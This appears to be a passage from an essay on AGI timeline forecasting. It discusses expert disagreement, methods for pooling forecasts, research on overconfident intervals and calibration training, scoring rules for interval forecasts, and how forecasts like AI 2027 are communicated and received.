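About 84% of the spread in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty, and 16% comes from disagreement between them. In forecasts of the labour force in 2050, disagreement accounts for 40% of the spread among the economists and 62% among the AI specialists.

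Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts an earlier analysis by Tom Cunningham, who thought they disagreed about AI itself. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have pictured different AI abilities when they read the same scenario, so some of the apparent disagreement about economic effects could be about AI itself.

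It would be a mistake to apply their finding to AGI dates, because people forecasting AGI are forecasting the pace of AI itself. The median economist expected growth in 2030 of 2% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, a difference that changes expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points, so disagreement about the pace of AI was bound to look small. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so economists who differ about 2050 may be disagreeing about AI in the decades between.

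### Ord's argument from disagreement

Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should make everyone's distribution broad. A forecaster with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that equally capable and well-informed people who disagree with her are closer to the truth. Yet when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer about half the time. Ord adds that the experts come from different fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

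Many people who disagree also have broad distributions. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

His argument is strongest against extreme probabilities. Suppose one person gives AGI a 2% chance within five years and another gives it 50%. If the first thinks there is a 10% chance that the second is right, her forecast more than triples, to 6.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%). If the second gives the first the same 10% chance of being right, his forecast falls only to 45.2%.

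How far a forecaster should move towards people who disagree with her depends on who counts as a peer, meaning someone with equally good evidence who is equally good at judging it. Track records don't settle this, since the XPT's superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of AI or superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. If she judged people by the dates they forecast, and treated anyone who says 2070 as ill-informed, nobody who disagreed with her could ever count as a peer.

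A crowd deserves more weight than one person only to the extent that its members reached their views separately. AI forecasters read the same papers and one another's posts. If the errors of 100 equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent forecasters (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.6)). For both groups in the 2023 project, whether their own peers changed their minds was highly informative. Following peers is sensible if they have learned something new, but it can also spread one person's mistake.

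People's beliefs about AGI also affect whether they join the field. Suppose one in ten of those who look into AGI conclude that it is near, and they are ten times as likely as the rest to work on it. They would make up 53% of the field, so a poll of the field would find a majority expecting early AGI, even though nine in ten of the people who looked into the question thought otherwise. A forecaster can't simply reverse this effect, because the people who stayed out may have studied the question less.

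Company leaders see unreleased systems, but they also have money at stake. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. A firm may also invest because it fears a rival will build AGI first.

A forecaster can decide how much weight to give a leader's prediction by asking how often he would make it if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were that close, and 60% of the time if it weren't. His prediction multiplies the forecaster's odds by only 1.5, which raises a forecast of 20% to 27%. The same prediction would raise it to 69% if it came from someone who would make it 90% of the time when it was true but only 10% of the time when it was false.

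These objections affect which people she should move towards, but they don't justify a narrow distribution. If shared errors and selection make the experts less reliable than they look, she has less evidence, and her band should probably be wider.

### Deferring only a little

Some forecasters take disagreement seriously but barely change their forecasts. A commenter on Ord's essay gave full automation of AI research and development perhaps a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter thought there were good arguments for this view, though they weren't clear-cut or easy for others to assess. By the commenter's account, deferring to other experts made the distribution a bit wider and the median somewhat later, but it also raised the probability of very early dates.

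That position is reasonable for someone who knows an argument her peers haven't considered, but weaker when they have considered the argument and remain unconvinced, as happened in the 2023 project.

The commenter distinguishes between a forecast based on one's own reasoning and the forecast one holds after allowing for what others think, and usually publishes something closer to the first. The aim is to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to figures that already contain other people's views. Here is a small one. Three forecasters publish in turn, and each later one averages her own view with the mean of what she has already read:

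| | Own view | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 60% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 35% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 27% | 41% |

When forecasters move towards figures already published, a reader who averages all the figures counts the first forecaster's opinion several times. If everyone published their estimates from both before and after deferring to others, the reader could combine only the estimates made before deferring. Each forecaster should still plan using her estimate after deference, since that is her best one.

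### Combining 50% and 2%

Once the forecaster has decided whose views to include, she needs a way to combine them. The simplest is the arithmetic mean. If one forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI within five years and another gives 2%, the mean is 26%.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 2% means odds of 1 to 49, so the geometric mean is √(1 × 1/49), or 1/7. Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 12.5%, less than half the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities.

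The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the two people has the right account of the world and she can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, her probability has to be 26%. The geometric mean of the odds is appropriate if both forecasts are imperfect readings of how strong the evidence is. Evidence multiplies odds, so this mean falls halfway between the two readings of its strength.

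The methods also respond differently to news. Suppose a new result doubles both people's odds of AGI within five years. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, to 2 to 7, or a probability of 22%. Someone using the arithmetic mean should also shift weight towards the first forecaster, whose view made such a result more likely. That forecaster's weight rises from 50% to 60%, and the combined probability rises from 26% to 41%.

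At longer horizons the choice matters even more. This table assumes that each person's yearly hazard stays constant:

| | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| Arithmetic mean | 26% | 51% | 59% | 67% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 53% | 94% | 99.9% |

The geometric mean is pulled towards whichever forecast is closer to 0 or 100%, so it gives the sceptic's forecast more weight at five years and almost none at a hundred. If the first forecaster allowed a 5% chance that AGI never comes, the hundred-year geometric mean would drop from 99.9% to about 75%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 67% to 64%. If the sceptic said 0.1% for the next five years instead of 2%, the geometric mean would fall from 12.5% to 3% and the arithmetic mean from 26% to 25%.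 It's hard to believe anyone can tell 2% from 0.1% on this question, so a method that depends so heavily on the difference is risky.

Much of the disagreement about AGI is over which account of AI is right, so the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the better default. It also matches Ord's reasoning, in which the other person turns out to be right half the time. The geometric mean of the odds suits people who share a general account of AI and differ only in how they read the evidence. Their forecasts will usually be close, and the two methods then give nearly the same result. For forecasts of 20% and 30%, the arithmetic mean gives 25% and the geometric mean gives 24.7%.

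### Why averaging curves widens the band

The same choice arises for whole distributions. Suppose two forecasters each have a bell-shaped curve with an 80% band 20 years wide, but their medians are 20 years apart. She can average their probabilities for each year, or average the dates they give for each percentile:

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
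| Second forecaster | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2033 | 2050 | 2067 |
| Average of their dates | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |

Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities gives a band about 33 years wide, although neither forecaster's own band is wider than 20. By the identity that Karger and colleagues use, the pooled variance is 61 from the forecasters' own uncertainty plus 100 from the gap between their forecasts, so disagreement accounts for 62% of it. Averaging the dates keeps the band at 20 years, so its width doesn't reflect the disagreement. That band also excludes 2035, although one forecaster thinks AGI has about a one-in-four chance of arriving by then.

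A wider band isn't always better. Karger and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's result that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. If both forecasters are calibrated and know different things, together they know more than either does alone, so their combined band should be narrower than either of their own. But in this example, one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance by 2050 and the other gives it 10%. Two calibrated people would rarely be that far apart, so at least one of them is probably too confident, which is a good reason to accept the wider band.

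### When to push the pooled figure further

After pooling forecasts, some people "extremise" the result, which means moving it further from 50%, often by raising the odds to a power greater than one. They do this because each person may hold evidence the others lack, and averaging doesn't add that evidence up.

Suppose two forecasters began with a 3% chance of AGI within five years, roughly what the base-rate method gives with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. Each then found some evidence and moved to 20%, which multiplied the odds by about eight. If they found the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 20%. If they found entirely separate evidence, the combined forecast should multiply the original odds by eight twice, which gives 67%.

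The usual formula would move this forecast the wrong way. Squaring the odds lowers 20% to 6%, because the formula assumes that everyone started from 50%. If everyone started from 3%, their separate evidence should push the pooled figure up, further from 3%.

AGI forecasters share most of their evidence, so there is little separate evidence to add up. Squaring the odds would also take the 12.5% from the earlier example down to 2%, which is the sceptic's forecast. Squaring them at every horizon would lower the early probabilities and raise the late ones, removing much of the width that the disagreement had justified. Organizers of forecasting tournaments can choose how far to extremise by testing different powers on many questions with known answers, but the arrival of AGI has no past cases to test them on.

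## Testing whether a band is too narrow or too wide

Nobody can check the width of a single AGI band against outcomes, but psychologists have checked thousands of ranges that people gave for other quantities, mostly ones the experimenters could look up. Most of the ranges were much too narrow. These results are good reason to distrust a narrow band, but they don't show how wide an AGI band should be.

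### Ranges for questions with known answers

Much of this research goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which first appeared in 1969. They asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of a quantity. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but 42% did. The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow, with twice as many true values outside as inside. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that telling everyone to widen their ranges isn't enough, because the size of the error varies a lot between people and questions.

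In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked three groups of people 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose ranges they would be comfortable giving a friend in conversation, and 55% of these contained the correct answer. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure of, but only 43% contained the correct answer. The third gave a best guess and a likely error on either side, and 45% of the resulting ranges contained the correct answer.

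The ranges were about equally wide in all three groups, although only the second group had to be 95% sure. People seem to choose a width that feels informative enough, whatever percentage the experimenter asks for. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the "80%" on a published AGI band unless the forecaster explains how she arrived at it.

The typical person would have had to make the ranges in the second group 17 times as wide for 95% of them to contain the truth. Applying that factor directly to AGI would be a mistake, because stretching a band of 2027–2035 to 17 times its width around its midpoint would give 1963–2099, with about half of the extra width in the past.

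Expertise doesn't reliably fix bands that are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and university students about the technology industry and the students' university, so each group was expert on one subject and not the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were narrower, so they contained it no more often than the novices' ranges did. An AI researcher may likewise have a better median than an outsider and still give a band that is too narrow.

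### Judging a range instead of producing one

People do much better when they are given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the answer than when they have to produce the range themselves. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) tested this with the populations of countries. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another twenty each judged the ranges produced by one student in the first group.

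The judges were overconfident by only about 10 percentage points, much less than the people who had produced the ranges. When the judges then produced their own ranges, they did as badly as the first group, so greater care doesn't explain their better result. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that in a later pair of experiments, judging the ranges "almost abolished" the overconfidence.

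Hansson and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember a few similar cases and treat them as representative. A student asked for Burma's population might remember the populations of four other Asian countries. If she uses the middle half of those four as her 50% range, it will contain the true figure only about 34% of the time, because four populations usually vary less than those of the whole continent and may also be centred in the wrong place. But if she is asked how likely Burma's population is to lie between 25 and 60 million, she can answer with the proportion of her four countries in that range, which is nearly right on average.

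AGI forecasters may be relying on a small sample of scenarios or models. Someone who has read three forecasts, for 2028, 2031 and 2035, could easily take 2028–2035 as the full range of possibilities. In a simulation by Hansson and colleagues, the full span of three remembered cases contained the target only about half the time.

This is a good reason to ask forecasters for the probability of AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years before asking for an 80% band, because they only have to judge dates they are given. It also fits with the later dates AI Impacts got when it asked about fixed years, though its surveys can't show which answers were more accurate.

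Asking for the two ends of a range separately also helps. In a study by Soll and Klayman (2004), 80% ranges that people gave in one step contained the truth 39% of the time. When people instead gave one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the ranges contained the truth 57% of the time. Perhaps the second question made them search their memories again.

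Another popular remedy, asking people to divide their probability among intervals covering every possible answer, has weaker support. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* reports that this made people less overconfident, but they may have put a little probability in each interval because the form seemed to require it. To keep this from affecting the results, *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022) measured confidence in a separate question. In one of its ten experiments, American football fans predicted a team's score, some of them spread their probability over eight intervals, and then all of them said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the actual score. Across the ten experiments, filling in the intervals usually made people more confident in their first guess and never reliably made them less confident.

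### What calibration training improves

Calibration courses have people answer many questions, state their confidence and then see how often they were right. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a three-to-four-hour commercial course. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of large cities. They also said whether statements comparing two cities were true and how sure they were.

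The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and considerably better after it. On the true-or-false questions they were already *under*confident, and the course made this worse. The analysts who improved most on one task weren't those who improved most on the other, even though both tasks were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and didn't make them better at judging how much they knew.

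For AGI, such a course is likely to help people whose bands are too narrow and harm people whose bands are already too wide, and they can't learn from the course which kind they have. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because most of the analysts took the second test within a few days of the course.

According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, less than an hour of training a year also improved forecasts of real events by participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. But Open Philanthropy points out that most of the project's questions were about events one to six months away. Groups famous for good calibration, such as weather forecasters and racetrack bettors, learn quickly whether they were right, while someone forecasting AGI in 2046 does not.

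No study has shown that calibration training improves forecasts twenty or more years ahead. The analysts' gains didn't carry over between two kinds of question about the same cities, so there is little reason to assume that practice on trivia will improve forecasts about AGI.

### How many bands a test needs

A forecaster can test her bands on questions that will have answers soon, such as next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue, but ten questions aren't enough to judge them. If her 80% bands contain the truth only half the time, she still has about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten answers will fall inside them. If the bands are calibrated, she has a 32% chance that seven or fewer will.

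Smaller errors take far longer to find. Suppose a forecaster's 80% bands cover only 70% of outcomes. A test that catches this error four times in five, and wrongly fails a calibrated forecaster only about 5% of the time, needs more than a hundred bands. It needs even more if the questions are related, because one unexpectedly good language model could push a dozen benchmark scores out of their bands at once.

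Whether AGI arrives by a given date provides very little evidence about whether a forecaster's band is too narrow or too wide. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, another gives it 50%, and a reader considers them equally credible. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and the reader should give the first a 62% chance of being the better forecaster. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the second by 2.5 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.2), and the first's chance falls to 29%.

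### Scoring a band

Counting hits also rewards overly wide bands, since anyone can hit every time by making their bands wide enough. The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an 80% band, the score is the band's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better.

To see why the multiplier is ten, suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to move the late end of her band from 2060 to 2061. She loses one point for the extra year of width either way, but saves ten points if AGI arrives after 2061. The move is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of that is above 10%, so she should keep moving the end later until only 10% of her probability lies beyond it. The same reasoning applies to the early end, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the 80% band she believes. The multiplier would be 4 for a 50% band and 40 for a 95%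 band.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the distribution she believes, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. Many plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2031 pays a penalty equal to the gap between her stated probability and the outcome. Her expected penalty is 0.32 if she states 20% but only 0.20 if she states zero, so she does better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the gap, which makes her expected penalty 0.16 if she states 20% and 0.20 if she states zero.

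A proper scoring rule can rank the same two forecasts in either order, depending on how it measures distance. Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster gives an 80% band of 2029–2126, the same as Toby Ord's band for transformative AI, and another gives 2027–2035. AGI then arrives in 2040. If the rule measures distance in years, the wide band scores 97, its width. The narrow band scores 8 for its width plus 10 for each of the 5 years it misses by. Its total of 58 is lower, so it ranks better.

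Distance can also be measured in logarithms of years from 2026, so that going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The wide band runs from 3 years to 100, so its width is the natural logarithm of 100/3, about 3.5. The narrow band runs from 1 year to 9, so its width is 2.2. It misses the outcome, at 14 years, by the logarithm of 14/9, or 0.44. Multiplying the miss by 10 gives a penalty of 4.4, so the narrow band scores 2.2 + 4.4 = 6.6, which is worse than the wide band's 3.5.

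| AGI arrives in | Wide band, years | Narrow band, years | Wide band, logarithms | Narrow band, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 107 | 8 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 2040 | 97 | 58 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 2060 | 97 | 258 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

When the bands are scored in years, the narrow band scores better than the wide one if AGI arrives before about 2044, nine years after the narrow band ends. Scoring in logarithms moves that cutoff to about 2036. The rule in years also hardly penalizes the wide band for missing AGI in 2028, because the miss adds only 10 points to the 97 it would receive anyway.

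The choice between measuring error in years and in logarithms should depend on which errors matter. Years make sense if every year of error matters about equally, as it might for an organization paying to keep an emergency team ready. But most people who use 5-, 20-, 50- and 100-year forecasts probably think an error of five years matters a great deal when AGI is three years away and hardly at all when it is eighty years away, so logarithms suit them better.

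A logarithmic scale exaggerates small differences very close to the starting date, since it gives the gap between one day and ten days the same weight as the gap between ten years and a century. Forecasters can avoid this by counting any arrival in the first year as if it came at the end of that year. They should agree on a scale beforehand, because afterwards each will be tempted to choose the one that favors their own forecast.

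### Scoring the whole curve

The interval score does not depend on how the probability is spread inside the band. Two other rules use the entire curve. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the time the event happened. That density is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that year. The *continuous ranked probability score* adds up the Brier scores of the forecaster's cumulative probabilities at every date. If the forecaster names one date with certainty, it equals the number of years by which the forecast was wrong.

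To apply these rules to the same two bands, we need full curves. If both are log-normal, the wide band's median is 2043 and the narrow band's is 2029. With AGI in 2040, the scores are:

| Rule (lower is better) | Wide band | Narrow band |
|---|---|---|
| Interval score, years | 97 | 58 |
| Interval score, logarithms | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Continuous ranked probability score, years | 7.4 | 8.2 |
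| Continuous ranked probability score, logarithms | 0.33 | 1.08 |

The first forecaster now wins even when time is measured in years, though narrowly, because her median was close to the truth. She gave the year from mid-2040 about a 2.1% chance and the second forecaster gave it 0.7%, so she does better on the logarithmic score by about three to one. That ratio is the same whether we measure time in years or in logarithms, because changing the scale adds the same amount to both scores. Forecasters who can't agree on a scale can therefore use the logarithmic score instead.

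The logarithmic score has two drawbacks. It gives no credit for a near miss, so if AGI arrives in 2040, a forecaster who put all her probability on 2039 does as badly as one who put it all on 2100. It is also infinite if AGI arrives in a year to which the forecaster gave no chance. The continuous ranked probability score avoids both problems, but if a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI never comes and it does come, every later year adds a small penalty and the total grows without limit. The usual remedy is to stop adding at an agreed date, such as 2126.

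Readers comparing published scores also need to check whether higher or lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that higher scores are better in an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery, while lower scores are better in most recent work.

### Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives

We can give a forecast a provisional score before the event it predicts has happened. Medical researchers do this when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know only that these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, so they score a model by the probability it gave to surviving that long. For AGI, the provisional logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to AGI not having arrived by now.

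On the same two curves, the chance of no AGI by October 2031 is 82% under the wide forecast and 28% under the narrow one. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favours the wide forecast by about three to one. By October 2035 the chances fall to 68% and 10%, and the ratio rises to almost seven to one. If AGI instead arrives in October 2028, the evidence favours the narrow forecast by about five to one.

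The interval score can also settle some comparisons early. Calculated in years, the narrow band's score grows by ten points for each year after 2035 without AGI, and passes 97 in about 2044. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the narrow band will have the worse score whatever happens later.

Provisional scores favour people who expect AGI late. Until AGI arrives, every checkpoint resolves as "not yet", so a forecaster who gave it no chance at all would have a perfect score. That score would become infinitely bad on the day AGI arrived. A provisional ranking should therefore show what each forecaster's score would be if AGI arrived in the following year.

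### Can a very wide band be wrong?

A forecast with a band as wide as Ord's 2029–2126 can still be tested on the probabilities it gives to dates inside the band. Critics say such a forecast can't be wrong because almost anything that happens in our lifetimes will fall inside the band, which is nearly true of the band alone. But Ord's figures also imply a 57–71% chance of AGI by 2046. Another forecaster could publish the same band and spread its 80% probability evenly, which would give only a 24% chance by that date. The two would advise a government very differently, and their scores would start to differ within a decade.

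A wide forecast can do worse than a simple formula. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to seventy years without AGI, gives a 58% chance of AGI within a century. If AGI arrives in 2040, the wide log-normal curve will have given that outcome about twice the probability that the rule did. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2126, the rule will have given that outcome about four times the probability that the curve did (42% against 10%). To show that her forecast is informative, a forecaster can publish the formula she expects to beat and say which outcomes would make her forecast do worse.

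Some of the complaint about wide bands comes from listeners' preference for narrow ones. In an earlier experiment that Yaniv and Foster describe, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300. The experimenters told them the answer was 159, which only the second range contained, but 90% still preferred the first.

Preferring the narrow estimate is quite reasonable if both were meant as 80% ranges. The narrow range is 10 wide and misses by 9, and the multiplier for a miss is 10, so its interval score is 100. The wide range scores 250, and lower scores are better. But if both were meant as 95% ranges, the multiplier is 40 and the narrow range scores 370, so the wide one does better. We can't say which estimate is better without knowing how sure the person claimed to be.

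Yaniv and Foster also note that forecasters get credit for being informative immediately, but get credit for accuracy only once the answer is known. For AGI that delay may last decades, which gives public forecasters a strong incentive to publish narrow bands. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects a worse score if she reports a band that is either narrower or wider than her beliefs justify.

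The critics are right about forecasters who give a wide band to avoid thinking. If a forecaster could learn in an afternoon that a training run planned for next year will cost ten times as much as this year's, she shouldn't give a wide band because she hasn't looked it up. Her band should reflect what she still doesn't know after a reasonable effort to find out.

### Signs that a band is falsely wide

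One sign that a band is the wrong width is that the probabilities depend on how the form divides the years. Suppose a forecaster puts 25% in each of four intervals: 2027–2035, 2036–2050, 2051–2100 and later. She has given AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2035. If the intervals had been 2027–2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2050 and later, splitting her probability evenly would have given 50%. Hu and Simmons suspect that some people even assign probability to intervals they consider impossible. The forecaster can answer again with different intervals and, where the two sets of answers conflict, decide which one she has reasons for.

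Round numbers are another sign. A forecast of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 implies a yearly hazard (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) of about 3% from now until the end of the century. This means that the enormous investment of the late 2020s makes AGI no more likely in those years than in the 2080s. The forecaster may believe that, or she may have picked three familiar dates. She can fix this by calculating the hazard for each period and moving the dates until the hazards match what she thinks.

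The late tail may also contain probability that she has never examined. If she gives a 30% chance that AGI comes after 2076 or never, she should be able to list the ways that could happen. She might give 5% to a lasting ban, 5% to a catastrophe that stops research, 10% to some missing idea that takes most of a century to find, and the other 10% to being wrong in ways she can't name. Some allowance for unknown mistakes is sensible, but they could also make AGI arrive earlier than she expects. Unless she has a reason to think they would mostly delay AGI, she should move part of that 10% to the early years.

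### Signs that a band is falsely narrow

Bands are probably most often too narrow because they cover the uncertainty within one model but leave out the chance that the model is wrong. For example, a forecaster might extrapolate the trend in task length and get an 80% band of 2027–2035, assuming that the trend continues and that long tasks are what matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that one of those assumptions fails, in which case the wide curve would be right. If she gives the wide curve 30% of the weight and the narrow curve 70%, the late end of her band moves from 2035 to 2058, while the early end hardly changes.

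A band can also be too narrow because the forecaster started from her best guess and added a few years on each side. To avoid this, she can set each end separately, as in Soll and Klayman's experiment. The course that Kelly and Mandel tested teaches people to start with absurdly wide ranges and narrow them, because people who start narrow and widen usually stop too soon.

A forecaster may doubt her own band when asked how likely it is to be right. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges at a stated confidence level, such as 90%, and later estimated that the same ranges would be right much less often, for example 50% of the time. A forecaster can put her 80% band away for a week, then ask herself how likely AGI is to arrive between those two dates. If her answer is 55%, she should widen the band until her answer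 is 80%.

Another sign that her band is too narrow is that she can easily explain a miss. If her band ends in 2035, she can imagine that it is 2036 and AGI hasn't arrived, then write down why. If she quickly thinks of several plausible reasons, such as a shortage of electricity or AI that excels at tests but can't be trusted with a long project, she probably believes that AGI has more than a 10% chance of arriving after 2035.

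Each of these exercises pushes a band in only one direction, so someone who does only half of them may overshoot, as the analysts did on their true-or-false questions. Another exercise from the same course works in both directions. The forecaster imagines that tomorrow a completely reliable source will reveal the date of AGI. She can either bet on her 80% band, winning $1,000 if the date falls inside it, or spin a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Her band is too narrow if she prefers the wheel and too wide if she prefers the bet, and she should adjust it until she has no preference.

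## Publishing, revising and using the forecast

After choosing four probabilities and testing her band, a forecaster has to present them to other people, many of whom will remember only one number. Which number they remember, and what they think it means, depends on how she states the forecast.

### One forecast in several formats

Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast is a good test case because he published the whole probability curve. The forecast is for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task.

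| Format | Statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then |
| Median | End of 2030 | The chances of arrival next year or after 2050 |
| Three percentiles | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% by some year after 2050 | Most of the detail between 2030 and 2050 |
| US presidential terms | 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later | Whether "later" means 2040 or never |
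| Cumulative probabilities | About 55% by late 2031, 76–90% by 2046 | How soon within the first five years |

The last row is rough and stops at 2046 because it has to be pieced together from the others.

Toby Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five years". He writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they treat it as a median. He imagines a policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's curve and sums it up as "no idea", since the AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord concedes that this summary undersells the forecast, which puts 63% of the probability before January 2033.

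Presidential terms suit officials, who already plan around them. The most likely term has only a 35% chance, so a plan made for that term alone ignores almost two thirds of the probability. The breakdown is also easy to update. If the current term ends without such AI and nothing else has changed, the chance for the next term rises to 49% (35 ÷ 72).

In conversation, even four numbers may be too many. One of Ord's readers had been telling friends that AI could well transform the world between 2030 and 2040, and most of them found this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think arrival before 2040 is probable. That is easy to repeat, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30%. Also, not every leading group thinks arrival before 2040 is probable, since LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Ord's own forecast,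 about one chance in five by 2031 and an even chance by 2038, includes numbers and still fits in a sentence.

Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because US colleges already publish the middle range of their students' SAT scores. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse most of his friends more than two. Neither had tested this. Most people in the experiment that Yaniv and Foster describe preferred a narrow, wrong range to a wide, correct one, so a forecaster should expect a wide band to sound worthless at first. She should also state the band's percentage, because listeners used to the loose ranges of ordinary conversation have no reason to assume that "2027 to 2050" means an 80% band.

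### Leading with the 10% year

Some campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence want forecasters to lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because they see that year as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. They argue that if astronomers thought there was a 10% chance of an alien spacecraft landing this year, governments would be doing far more than they are doing about AI.

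Whether 10% is the right threshold depends on how the cost of preparing compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose preparing costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if AGI arrives. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of arrival is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. If the loss is ten times the cost, the right deadline is the 10% year, meaning the year by which the forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of having arrived. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the deadline is the 1% year, and if it is only twice the cost, the deadline is the median year. A government drafting an emergency plan and a student choosing a degree should therefore take different deadlines from the same forecast.

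The definition of AGI also matters most at the early end of a curve. The campaigners took their 10% from an aggregate of forecasting sites. Critics objected that some of its questions use tests, such as video games and school mathematics, that a harmless system could pass.

Publishing the 10% year alone also risks the forecaster's credibility. If the chance of AGI stays at 10% a year, the 10% year is always one year away, and five such warnings in a row have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing without AGI. Her probability would have been right each time, but much of her audience would have stopped listening. Giving the median as well makes that less likely.

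### How people read *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland later explained that the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, because giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding as a group. He thinks a scenario can fairly use any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles if its writers are open about the choice.

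One defence of the early date compares the scenario to a project plan. The steps someone can list may add up to four months, but she expects the project to take six because something she can't name will probably delay it. A step-by-step scenario tends to leave out such delays. A critic answered that the public would remember only the date, and that once 2027 had passed, many people would decide the writers were always wrong. The critic thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have been wiser. Others thought it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come early, even if the chance of that was below 50%.

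In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus concluded from this revision that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". He also reported that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

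He may turn out to be right about that, but Kokotajlo's revision is weak support for it. Two months later Kokotajlo still gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during that term.

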